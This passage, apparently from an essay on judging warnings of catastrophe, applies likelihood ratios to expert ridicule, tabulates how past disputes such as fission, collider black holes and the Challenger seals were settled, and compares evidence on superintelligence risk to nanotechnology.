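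A likelihood ratio can show how much ridicule should count against a warning, as it can for strangeness. Suppose, again with invented figures, that people laugh at 60 per cent of true warnings and 80 per cent of false ones. The ratio is 60 ÷ 80, or 0.75. Someone who gave a warning a 10 per cent chance of being true, or odds of one to nine, should multiply those odds by 0.75 if people laugh at it. That gives odds of one to twelve, or about 7.7 per cent. If nobody laughs, which happens with 40 per cent of true warnings and 20 per cent of false ones, the ratio is 2 and the estimate should rise to about 18 per cent.

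On these figures, laughter is slight evidence against a warning. People who say that experts laughed at Szilard too are treating laughter as evidence in favour. That is right only if experts laugh at a larger share of true warnings than of false ones. Nobody has measured the real rates. Doing so would require a list of warnings compiled before anyone knew which would prove true, and a record of how experts received each one.

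### How the disputes ended

| Claim | What settled it | Time from the claim |
|---|---|---|
| An asteroid struck at the end of the dinosaurs' age | A crater of the right age and size | 11 years |
| A neutron chain reaction can release nuclear energy | The discovery of fission, then a working reactor | 9 years |
| A bomb might set fire to the atmosphere | A calculation, then the test | About 3 years |
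| A collider might make a black hole that eats the Earth | Calculations checked against old stars, as far as physicists can settle it | 9 years |
| Self-copying machines might spread out of control | Nothing so far | 40 years and counting |

Neither ridicule nor credentials settled any of these disputes. Luis Alvarez and Richard Smalley both had Nobel Prizes, but people kept arguing in both cases until there was something to measure.

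A calculation was enough to answer a warning when physicists had a well-tested theory and could check it against observations. The calculation for the Castle Bravo test failed because the designers had left out a reaction, even though the theory was sound. Official reviews helped mostly by making people write down their reasons, which let Tegmark and Bostrom find the gap in the collider report.

A review is of little use if the people running it have too much to lose from an unwelcome answer. In January 1986 Roger Boisjoly and other engineers warned that the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger*'s boosters might fail in the cold. They were insiders and had a formal meeting about it the night before the launch. NASA's managers reacted with disdain, the launch went ahead, and seven people died. Price points out that the engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warning either.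 They had a judgement based on limited evidence, which is often all anyone has when a decision is due.

Price also thinks that objections like the one about Pascal's wager don't apply to AI, because the probabilities people give are "very far from tiny". That is true of the survey answers, but like Fermi's 10 per cent, they are opinions rather than measurements.

Superintelligence is most like nanotechnology in the evidence available. In both cases there is no finished machine to observe and no reliable way to calculate what one would do, which is why the 2006 nanotechnology reviewers asked for experiments.
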